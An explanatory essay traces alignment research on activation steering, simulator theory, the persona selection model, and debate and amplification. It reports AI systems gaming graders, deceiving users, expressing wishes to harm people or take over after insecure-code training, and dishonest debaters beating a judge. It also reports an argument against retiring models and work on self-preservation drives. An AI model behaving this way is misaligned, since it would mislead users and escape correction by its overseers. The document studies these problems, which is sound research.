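Panickssery and colleagues soon made the method more reliable with contrastive activation addition. They recorded the activations for a desired and an undesired answer to each of many questions, rather than using a single pair of prompts, and averaged the differences. Averaging removes much of what is specific to any one question. The resulting vectors controlled several traits, including how often a model made things up.

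By 2025 enough people were working on steering to need a common benchmark. *AxBench* (2025) tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", gives the result that attracted most attention. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into separate features, and researchers steer with it by turning one feature up. Prompting and fine-tuning also consistently did better than the other methods that edit activations.

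One group has since trained steering interventions that came much closer to the performance of prompting and also resisted some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its instructions. Steering could plausibly be useful for this, because a user can override a written instruction more easily than a change to the model's activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* had been unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose the features, steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights. They called their paper a partial rebuttal, which is accurate because coming close to LoRA doesn't show that steering beats a well-written prompt.

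### The Gemini project

Turner had meanwhile joined Google DeepMind, where he and colleagues tried steering on its Gemini models. In 2025, he and Mark Kurzeja described the outcome as "largely negative".

They hoped steering would make Gemini more truthful and outperform fine-tuning and prompts with worked examples. Contrastive activation addition had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. The team therefore used BiDPO, which trains the steering vector directly so that adding it makes correct answers more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. They trained the vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions.

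The method looked excellent on the first version of Gemini 1.5. Training on a single question raised the score by more than 10 percentage points. The vector also seemed to help on a different test for made-up answers, where accuracy rose from 25% to 56% in one case. Another team at Google tried steering for its own purposes and strongly preferred it to written instructions.

Then Google updated the model. The table shows TruthfulQA scores from the report on TurnTrout. The two values marked "about" are the unsteered score plus the reported gain.

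| Method | Gemini 1.5 Flash, first version | Gemini 1.5, second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 worked examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

Steering worked about as well as before, but the new model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. Turner and his colleagues later thought the first version had been unusually poor at this, and that they could have saved a lot of time by noticing. Most of the other good signs disappeared too. The colleagues who had preferred steering now strongly preferred written instructions. The improvement on the second test came from a labelling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers. The team also came to think TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions were poor, so the vector may only have captured patterns in them.

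According to the report, BiDPO did not beat the stronger baselines, "ending the project". The team had a prediction that could fail, tested it, wrote down what the result meant and changed its work in response. Few episodes in the history of these frameworks are so easy to interpret, partly because the question was narrow and the team had a number to compare its result with.

They concluded only that this way of steering was not worth using on these models when simpler methods did as well or better. They remained excited about conditional steering, which applies a vector only when certain conditions hold. That might avoid a side effect they had noticed, in which a vector that slightly improved truthfulness made the model worse at general questions when it reasoned step by step. The result had no bearing on shard theory, which implies nothing about whether a vector should beat 256 worked examples.

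### Where Turner and Pope went

Turner's later work moved from changing a finished network to controlling how it learns. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to choose which parts of the network learn from which examples. During training, the learning signal flows backwards through the network, and the method multiplies it by a number that depends on the example and the location in the network. In most of the experiments, this number was either 1, which lets the signal through, or 0, which blocks it. The network still computes its output as usual, but a blocked part learns nothing from that example. Developers might, for instance, confine everything a model learns about making viruses to one region and then delete that region.

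Gradient routing has some connection to shard theory. Nobody knows how to find a shard in a network, but a developer who decides in advance where something will form has less need to look for it. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page lists gradient routing among its related posts, along with a November 2024 essay by Turner on whether AI systems might seek power for its own sake. But gradient routing, like steering, would work just as well if shard theory were wrong.

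In March 2026, Turner still presented shard theory as an answer to "glaring problems" that he and Pope had noticed in older arguments about alignment. In a footnote, he claimed that his team's experiments gave "strong evidence" that AI systems learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. The maze study supports that claim for one small network, in a setting where such a blend was likely under almost any theory. It is much weaker evidence about AI systems in general, or about people.

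Turner has since left Google DeepMind for reasons unrelated to his research. He recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he began by opposing Google's sales of cloud services to parts of the US Department of Homeland Security, after its officers had killed at least two people in January 2026. His campaign grew into an attempt to stop Google from signing a military contract with the Pentagon. He was still at the company in May, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as having spent two months trying to prevent the deal, but he had resigned by mid-July. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) describes the contract as allowing any lawful government use of Gemini, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he could not stay "in good conscience".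 It is unclear where he went next.

A founder of shard theory left his laboratory in 2026. Only months earlier, in December 2025, he and Alex Cloud had invited applications from researchers who wanted them as mentors, which suggests that he did not leave because he had lost faith in the framework.

When Pope appeared on AXRP in June 2023, his doctoral work applied language-processing techniques to biological classification. He did not co-author the maze paper or the activation addition paper, though the maze paper thanks him for helpful conversations. It is unclear where he works now or whether he still holds the theory.

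## Simulator theory and the persona selection model

Pope and Turner wanted to explain how rewards give a system its values. "Simulators", an essay published in September 2022, described what a language model is like before it is trained with rewards. It argued that such a model is not an agent, although agents appear in the text it produces. The essay appeared under the name janus, a pseudonym shared by two people at Conjecture, a London alignment company. By the end of the year both had left, and Conjecture had concluded that the research was going too slowly.

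The idea outlasted the project. In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI assistants, published *The Persona Selection Model*, a closely related account of why assistants behave as they do. They claimed no originality for the ideas and listed janus among the people who had discussed them before.

### Simulators and simulacra

In 2022, alignment researchers still sorted possible AI systems into types that dated from before language models worked well. An agent pursues a goal without waiting for instructions, an oracle answers questions truthfully, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one specific job. Janus compared these types with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and found that the model could imitate any of them without reliably being one. Given a question, GPT-3 might answer it or add four more, since a list of questions is also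 plausible text. One user got a correct answer by telling GPT-3 to simulate a super-smart version of itself. According to janus, this worked because the prompt now looked like the start of a text likely to continue with a correct answer.

Janus proposed the word "simulator" for a model of this kind, and "simulacra" for the characters and processes in the text. To generate text, a program runs the language model on a prompt, picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and repeats. Take an invented prompt: *Dr Reyes closed the door. "I have your test results," she said, "and*. On one run the text might continue, *they are fine. Go home and get some sleep."* On another it might continue, *your employer has offered me a lot of money for them."*

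The prompt and the weights are the same, and only the random picks differ. The first Dr Reyes wants to reassure her patient, and the second wants to be paid. Once the second sentence is in the text, the model gives high probability to what a corrupt doctor might do next, such as lying to a suspicious nurse. The two doctors are simulacra and the model is the simulator. It makes sense to ask whether either doctor wants to help the patient, but little sense to ask whether the model does.

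Janus compared the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so it would be a mistake to treat the failure as a limit of physics. Janus thought people were making a similar mistake when they saw GPT-3 answer one prompt poorly and concluded that it could not do the task.

Some heavy users thought of GPT-3 as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus objected that an agent that cared about predicting text would try to make text more predictable, get better at predicting, and avoid being switched off. Pretraining does not reward any of this. During pretraining, the model's output never becomes part of the text it has to predict next, so steering text towards easy passages could not improve its score.

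Janus also proposed a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. A model that gets better at prediction may write foolish characters more convincingly instead of writing cleverer ones. The thesis is reassuring about the simulator but much less so about the simulacra, the characters it simulates, because a model that can produce any character can produce dangerous ones.

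### Which claims could fail?

Part of the essay proposes a name for powerful predictors, because Janus argued that researchers had trouble thinking about them without one. A name can't be false, only more or less useful. The essay's central claim is that GPT is a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning insofar as training has produced something that aims at prediction. If researchers caught a pretrained model pursuing a secret goal, a supporter could reply that this model was not inner-aligned. The condition therefore protects the claim roughly as Lakatos's protective belt protects a hard core.

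Other claims are easier to test. Janus expected a model's abilities to vary greatly with the prompt, and by 2022 users had found many examples. But someone who had used GPT-3 for a few hours could have expected the same without having heard of simulators.

A riskier claim is that a pretrained model has no preferences of its own that persist from one text to another. Marks and colleagues report an experiment that bears on this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promises one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. The task is to calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result. Because the model is continuing the user's message, it is not speaking as the assistant, and a predictor with no preferences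 should treat the coin as fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

The researchers repeated this with fifty versions, pairing five tasks that the model likes with five that it dislikes and swapping which side of the coin went with which task. Swapping the sides matters because writers may mention heads more often. The preference held across the versions. In the same test, the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

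So janus's claim about pretrained models passed this test, at least for one model and one sort of preference. The result for the finished assistant is less favourable to simulator theory. After further training, the model's predictions favoured what the assistant would like, even in a passage supposedly written by somebody else. This does not refute janus, whose argument concerned pretraining, but nearly everyone who uses a language model today uses one that has had a lot of further training.

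The essay's boldest claims were about predictors far more powerful than GPT-3. Testing these claims on existing models would require the usual assumption that stronger systems will resemble weaker ones.

### "It predicts the next token"

A reviewer on LessWrong thought the core thesis of simulator theory was wrong and had led many people to confidently draw mistaken conclusions. The reviewer defined a simulator as something that works out a rule for how a system changes from one moment to the next, then applies it repeatedly until it reaches the moment of interest. The reviewer doubted that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, predicts text by simulating whatever produced it.

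The review drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page contains the line "8,051 = 83 × 97". Its author may have picked two prime numbers and multiplied them, but a model that has seen only "8,051 =" must factor the number to predict the rest. Imitating the author's thinking would not help, because the author never had to find the factors. The reviewer concluded that much of what a good predictor does is ordinary problem-solving. The reviewer also concluded that most of janus's sentences stop making sense without the idea of a process that steps forward through time.

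Defenders answered that the reviewer had misread Janus's claim, which was that the text evolves step by step and the model is the rule that takes it from one state to the next, not that GPT contains a small copy of the Earth. One defender compared this with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that forecasts the weather from patterns in past weather without working through the physics of the atmosphere. Janus had written that people can reproduce human behaviour convincingly without emulating a brain. Janus had also written that a good predictor could exceed the abilities of everyone in its training data, and the essay agrees with Yudkowsky's argument on that point.

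This reply saves the thesis by weakening it, as the reviewer pointed out. Almost any system that works in steps could count as a simulator in this sense. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also looks ahead from one position to the next, and calling it a simulator doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. A defender replied that a language model given the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen may continue in his style, whereas AlphaZero will look for the strongest move. The defender conceded that the simulator framing is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction. Its advantage is that it expresses the relevant ideas in fewer words, so people can build on them.

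That concession seems right, and it limits what the theory could have achieved. The word "simulator" would add nothing for someone who knew exactly what was in the training data and could reason perfectly about the effects of training on it, but nobody can do that, so shorthand can still be useful. One defender said it had helped to clear up two confusions, treating GPT-3 as a rational agent with a hidden goal and dismissing it as a "stochastic parrot" that could only repeat patterns without understanding anything. The simulator picture explains how a model with no goal of its own could still represent the world and produce goal-directed behaviour.

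The best argument for the essay is that GPT-3 fit none of the types of AI in "Oracles, Genies, Sovereigns, Tools", a chapter of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One defender thought that anyone who claimed to have been right about everything in 2014 would be ignoring the shocking discovery that developers could copy intelligence out of data by training a model to predict that data. This is a fair point about GPT-3, but the old types have since become more apt because companies trained their models to fit them. A chatbot that follows instructions is a lot like a genie, and a coding assistant that works through a long task behaves like an agent. Janus had allowed for this by describing such roles as things a simulator can do, but the essay gave little guidance about what happens when developers put enormous effort into training a simulator to play a single role.

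### Where the writers went

In November 2022, Conjecture (2022) published a review of its first eight months, signed by Connor Leahy, the chief executive, and three colleagues, not including janus. The company said the essay had been popular and hoped it had sharpened people's intuitions, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about such models had not found the framing helpful. Conjecture thought it had spent too many months on one main output instead of looking for new evidence or trying to settle disagreements between researchers. Overall, it said, this line of research "made much slower progress than expected".

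The verdict is about pace and usefulness and does not imply that simulator theory was false. Conjecture was just as critical of its interpretability research and its training programme for new researchers, and wrote that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Like MIRI, it was choosing what to pursue in the belief that time was short, and it thought alignment researchers had to move much faster than traditional science. Conjecture then turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in humanlike ways, and many of its interpretability researchers left.

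Outside critics of Conjecture were in some ways harsher. They found the simulator framing helpful, especially for newcomers, but thought that most people working on language model alignment already had similar ideas. They wrote that the essay's more speculative claims would have been new and important if true, but that it gave no rigorous argument or experimental evidence for them. They advised the company to test its conjectures at some point. Neither they nor Conjecture pointed to a result against the theory.

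Both people behind the pseudonym left Conjecture in late 2022. A small group held a seminar series to look for the theory's main structures and open problems, and the organisers described the theory as still under active development. *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) drew on the theory to propose that researchers use language models to extend their own thinking, with a person guiding the text at each step, instead of handing the research over to autonomous AI agents. This makes sense if a predictor can produce things other than agents, since people can then use it without having it produce an agent.

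In a later review of "Simulators", janus withdrew nothing. Janus wrote that the essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" and that people who found controversial claims in it had mostly misread it. Janus would have written it differently, but added, "I still endorse all I remember writing." Janus gave personal reasons for not continuing. The ideas had formed about two years before the essay appeared, and janus had grown frustrated with requests to explain and defend an old version of them. Janus lacked the motivation to write more, but listed work that someone should do, such as making the comparison with physics precise and finding out how other kinds of training change a simulator. Janus also wrote that if the essay turned out to be their most significant contribution, it would feel like having "failed abysmally".

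Janus's later work is mostly about the characters (simulacra) rather than the simulator. In 2025 janus and Antra Tessera founded Anima, a nonprofit institute that studies how individual language models behave and campaigns for companies to preserve old ones. Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, argued that retiring a language model is wrong because at least part of what is lost can't be recovered, and included an appendix on self-preservation drives in language models. In 2022 janus had written that GPT doesn't seem to mind when a scene ends and takes a character with it. The two positions are compatible, since a character may care about things that a predictor does not, and companies have trained today's models to keep playing one character.

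### From many characters to one assistant

ChatGPT came out about three months after the essay, and readers soon extended the theory to it. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described ChatGPT as GPT simulating a particular character, the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. On this view, the model is still simulating after training, and human raters teach it which character to simulate by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

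"Role play with large language models", by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues, brought the idea to academic readers when *Nature* published it in 2023. The paper uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person picks an object at the start, but a language model need not have picked anything. If the user regenerates its final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. Several characters, each with a different object in mind, remain possible until the model has to name one. Janus was surprised that *Nature* had accepted the paper, since neither it nor "Simulators" seemed to contain the kind of claim that academics usually consider substantial.

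Nostalgebraist returned to the subject in 2025 with a long essay, "the void", about how little the developers of the first assistants had decided about the character. In 2021, Anthropic researchers had produced an early assistant by giving a pretrained model fourteen sample conversations in which an AI behaves helpfully, then having it write the AI's side of the next one. No such assistant existed yet, so the model had no real examples to copy. The samples showed that the character was helpful and polite, but the model had to infer what sort of being would talk like that. The title refers to this gap. Later models have more information about the character because their training data includes a great deal of text by and about earlier assistants.

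By this stage, simulator theory had led to a practical question about how training determines what the character is like. Anthropic's version, the persona selection model, starts with that question.

### What the persona selection model claims

Marks and colleagues argue that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. During post-training, the further training that turns the model into a product, developers refine its picture of one persona, which the researchers call the Assistant. In their view, people who use an AI assistant are mostly interacting with this character, and its traits largely explain how the system behaves.

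The researchers distinguish the language model from the Assistant, as janus did. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs or wishes to the language model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel.

The persona selection model implies that training a model to give response *y* to message *x* will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say *y* in reply to *x*. Developers should therefore ask what sort of character that is.

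To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a careful professional and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose also that a careful professional slips a security hole into a program without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious character does so 90% of the time. After one such example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 48%. After two, it is about 99%. But if the user had asked for an insecure program, perhaps to teach a class about security, both characters would have written one equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

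### Insecure code and old birds

Something like this happens in real models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it also began to say it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models with this training give "evil" answers to unrelated questions roughly 20% to 40% of the time, while the same models without it almost never do.

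If training worked exactly like the calculation above, the figure should be close to 100%. It may be lower because a careless but friendly programmer would also write insecure code. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to treat each training example as simply evidence about the character.

Emergent misalignment alone does not require characters. A model might have learned something as simple as "do bad things". Another experiment is more useful here. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, stating for instance that the United States has 38 states. Nothing about birds is evil, and the number of states has no direct connection with them. Both answers do make sense from somebody writing in the nineteenth century. (They also make sense in an old book, so the model may be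 inferring what kind of document it is in and not only who is speaking.)

Wang and colleagues examined the internals of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, after training had made it broadly misaligned. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that had become more active, which they called the "toxic persona" feature. Misaligned behaviour increased when they turned the feature up and decreased when they turned it down. In the pretraining data, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the training drew on a type of character the model had already learned. This is good evidence that the model reused something from pretraining, but a feature for wrongdoing in general would presumably respond to those quotations too.

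The invented example about the security class also has a real counterpart. When researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. This method is called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to the way praising a child for bullying teaches the child to be a bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in the school play teaches the child to act. This is probably the strongest of these results, because the experimenters changed only what the code implied about its author, and the effect on the rest of the model's behaviour largely went away. An account based only on the responses would predict the same outcome in both cases.

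In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German. This is hard to explain if training only strengthens behaviour that has already occurred. It is what one would expect if the model had learned a fact about a character and then played the character accordingly.

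Some of the evidence is closer to anecdote. Researchers wrote the start of a private line of reasoning for Claude Opus 4, stopping just before it named the assistant's secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example from discussions of AI takeover, and it is hard to see how Anthropic's training could have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model evidently picked the kind of secret goal that AIs have in stories.

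### What the model can explain away

An author can make a mistake that the character would not have made, and Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain behaviour that no humanlike character would show. Language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 while solving much harder problems. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out privately that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, although nobody would expect them to work on a person. The researchers suggest that in all these cases the model is still trying to simulate the Assistant but doing it badly.

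This may well be true, but it is also an auxiliary assumption of the kind that worried Meehl. If humanlike behaviour supports the theory and unhumanlike behaviour shows a limitation of the simulator, few observations can count against it. The theory is similarly flexible when people use it to explain behaviour after the fact. Google's Gemini models have sometimes fallen into long spirals of self-reproach. One writer has suggested that Google trained Gemini to be agreeable and to double-check its work, and that an anxious people-pleaser best fits that description. This explanation is plausible, but if Gemini had turned out serene, someone could have argued equally well that the same training describes a patient craftsman.

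Predictions made before a model is trained would be stronger evidence than explanations made afterward. For example, researchers could ask volunteers which other traits they would expect in a person who gives a certain narrow kind of answer, then train a model to give such answers and check whether it develops those traits and not others. The inoculation experiments come fairly close to such a test. So does a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data. The resulting assistants behaved better or worse accordingly.

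### Heavy reinforcement learning

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character accounts for, and they treat this as the most important limitation. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the language model resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other end, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. People in the field call this agent a shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction.

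An intermediate case is a system whose training has taught it when to switch characters. Suppose a language model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives its users, but examining each character's honesty would reveal nothing wrong, because Bob is telling the truth and Alice never gets the question.

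There are two reasons to think that the characters will account for most of the behaviour. Post-training may teach a model little that is new and mainly draw out what it can already do. And if a model has already learned to simulate people who pursue goals, it can meet the training objective more easily by adapting one of those characters than by building a new kind of agent from scratch. Marks and colleagues compare this with evolution, which has adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

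Large amounts of reinforcement learning could undermine both arguments. Networks that start from random weights and never see human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so reinforcement learning can produce agents that pursue a goal effectively without any characters to draw on. The evidence on whether post-training teaches language models anything new is mixed. One study found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The researchers expect the first argument to weaken as companies scale up post-training. They are less sure about the second, but can imagine it failing if developers train models for work that has no human equivalent, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once.

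"The Persona Selection Model" adds that companies scaled up post-training considerably in 2025, and reports the impression that the model did not become any worse at predicting what assistants do. OpenAI's o3 would be a good test case, because its later checkpoints increasingly did whatever they believed their grader wanted. This behaviour could come from a persona resembling an exam-conscious pupil, or from a drive towards high scores that belongs to no character. So far there is no agreed way to decide between these explanations.

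The coin-flip experiment also has several possible explanations. The language model itself may have come to share the Assistant's preferences, which would fit the shoggoth view. The Assistant's traits may instead have spread to the other people the model writes about, or the model may have learned to expect stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues think the result counts against the view that a finished assistant is still purely a predictor, the view closest to a literal reading of "Simulators". But when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a pretrained model would. They take this as evidence against the stronger versions of the shoggoth view, since the model showed no sign of pursuing a goal outside its conversations.

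### What changed on the way

Simulator theory did not fade the way "level of aspiration" did. Conjecture set it aside because progress was slow, janus stopped developing it without retracting any of it, and researchers at a leading AI company developed their own version of it and gathered evidence for that version. It is harder to say how much of this is due to "Simulators", because Marks and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Jacob Andreas and several later works, and other researchers had similar ideas before janus published.

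The persona selection model leaves out much of simulator theory. Janus described a language model as a kind of physics for text and wanted to know what would happen as prediction became arbitrarily powerful, while Anthropic's researchers are concerned with the assistants that companies sell now. Janus paid most attention to the variety of characters that a well-chosen prompt could produce, whereas the researchers want to know how to give one character a good personality and maintain it. They advise developers to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, because otherwise a model that learns it is an AI has characters like the Terminator as role models. They also advise against training an assistant to claim that it doesn't know something when it isn't allowed to say, since a character who tells small lies may tell larger ones. Finally, they recommend treating the Assistant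 reasonably well whether or not it has feelings, because a humanlike character that believes people have mistreated it may behave resentfully.

The largest change is to the claim janus cared about most. In "Simulators", janus wanted a word for something that plays roles with nobody behind them, and saw no evidence that anybody was there. Marks and colleagues treat this as one possibility among several, and are unsure which is true of the systems they help build.

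## Iterated amplification and debate

Outside critics advised Conjecture to test its ideas about simulators at some point. The researchers who developed iterated amplification and debate tested theirs early, using human participants in place of the AI systems. In 2020 they reported a problem they couldn't fix.

Iterated amplification and debate both address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor can't judge directly. Training on human preferences assumes that people can tell which of two answers is better, which is reasonable for recipes but much less so for power grid designs.

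### How amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building the training signal for a hard question out of answers to easier ones. Suppose a person has time to read 30 pages of a contract and say whether they allow a landlord to evict a tenant without notice. Developers train a first model to do the same. They then proceed as follows:

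1. They give the person a 300-page contract and ten copies of the model.
2. The person hands each copy 30 pages, reads the ten answers, and combines them into an answer about the whole contract.
3. The developers train a new model to produce that answer by itself.
4. They repeat the process with ten copies of the new model, which together can handle 3,000 pages.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. Each round trains M to imitate Amp(M). Researchers call this training step distillation and the whole method iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). They hope that a person with a team of current models can always supervise a slightly more capable successor. If the first model behaves well and no round introduces a fault, the last model should behave well too.

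Christiano and colleagues tested the method on algorithmic tasks, where it learned complex behaviour efficiently without an external reward function. A contract may be harder to split into parts than these tasks, which tend to divide cleanly, because a clause on page 20 may seem harmless until someone reads a definition on page 250. The person therefore has to know which follow-up questions to ask.

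### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue against each other. The systems take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human then judges which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both systems improve by playing many rounds, as game-playing programs do.

Given the same contract, one debater might say that the landlord can't evict without notice. The other cites clause 212, which allows it. The first replies that clause 9 limits clause 212 to commercial tenants, and the second answers that schedule 3 lists this tenant as commercial. The judge now has to check only one line of schedule 3. If the debaters are good enough, a false claim anywhere in the argument should lead to a small mistake that the judge can see.

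Irving and his co-authors supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, treating the judge as a computer that can work only for a modest time. If two debaters play perfectly, such a judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This class probably contains many problems whose answers the judge could never check alone. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that the result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

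Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, told AXRP in April 2021 that debate is closely related to amplification. Both assume that people can split a hard question into easier ones, and split those again, until a weaker judge can check each piece, an assumption researchers call factored cognition. In amplification the person and the models cover all the pieces, while in debate the debaters choose one path through them.

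According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI's researchers had the more basic objection that approaches of this kind only obscured the core difficulties of alignment. Christiano was not convinced that there was a deep core difficulty and was relatively optimistic about amplification.

### Trying it with people

The research nonprofit Ought (2020) tested factored cognition on film reviews. Its staff created short, structured arguments for true and false claims about a review. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step held up.

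Without a supporting argument, evaluations were no better than chance at separating true claims from false ones. With arguments one or two levels deep, they did better than chance across a range of settings, because participants caught implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims. This is mildly encouraging because it shows that people who each see a fragment can jointly learn something about the whole, at least for very short arguments about an easy subject. Ought warned that its methods had limitations.

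The OpenAI experiments were a harder test because one side was trying to win with a false answer. Two people debated a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know the solution. Barnes and Christiano reported the results in *Debate update* (2020). They chose judges who passed a short test of attention and critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges were careful but would still find the debate problems hard.

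Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them:

- Some debaters were evasive and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The new rules made both sides state explicit claims, and each round then went deeper into one of them.
- Some used a word loosely and decided later what they had meant. An AI debater's opponent could question a saved copy of it, made when it used the word, that did not know where the debate had gone since. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.
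- Some exaggerated their confidence. If the true probability of a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, that debater will look slightly more accurate 98% of the time. The researchers therefore replaced simple wins with a score that heavily penalises overconfidence in the other 2%.

Then they found a strategy that no change of rules would stop.

### One false step

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two primes and published as a challenge. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, which nobody has found.

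Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factors. If it has any, one must lie between 2 and its square root. The dishonest debater picks a number X in that range and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to find the factor to say which. If the judge asks about one half, the dishonest debater splits it again. Ten rounds of splitting would divide the full range into 1,024 pieces. The claim would be true of all but one, and neither debater would know which one.

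The judge sees a long argument in which every step looks fine. One debater says there must be a mistake somewhere, and the other asks where. The exchange would be exactly the same if the argument were correct and the honest debater were the one defending it.

Checking a few random steps of a long argument hardly helps if a single false step can ruin it. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be entirely correct or to contain one false step. If she checks ten steps and finds no error, the probability that the argument is flawed falls from 50% to about 49.7%. If a wrong conclusion had required 100 false steps, ten checks would have found at least one about 65% of the time. Random checks therefore work much better on robust arguments, which reach a wrong conclusion only if many steps are false.

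Barnes and Christiano did not think RSA-2048 would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince a judge that factoring is hard and that failing to produce a counterexample proves little. They worried more about their physics problems because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics problem they had studied.

The dishonest debater picks a plausible claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this with further claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 0.1%, so the debater has almost certainly relied on at least one false claim without knowing which.

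An experienced physicist might well find the result suspicious, but her reason may be that she has solved hundreds of problems and this approach feels messy, which is hard to prove to a layperson one step at a time. The judge also cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones were long too. Of the two honest examples the researchers published, one had around 30 claims and the other had more than 20, even though much of each argument was still missing. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to favour the honest side.

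### What the finding changed

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could establish any answer supported by an argument whose steps a person can understand, even if the whole argument was far too long to write down. They now called this hope "overly optimistic". They wrote that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debater has enough power to verify.

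In complexity terms, this was a large retreat. The original result let the judge decide problems in PSPACE, and cross-examination had extended this to a larger class. With realistic debaters the class shrinks to MA, which roughly covers problems with a complete proof short enough to write out for the judge to check. A reader suggested that the debaters write out their full arguments at the start. One of the researchers replied that this would work and was close to how they expected to run debate in practice, but it meant giving up the hope of handling arguments too long to write out.

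They did not call the original protocol unsound. The 2018 theorem still holds for debaters with unlimited computing power. The failure was in the auxiliary assumption that real debaters, using clever representations of a problem, would be enough like unlimited ones. Lakatos's astronomer could replace such an assumption and keep his theory, but most of the proposal's promise depended on this one.

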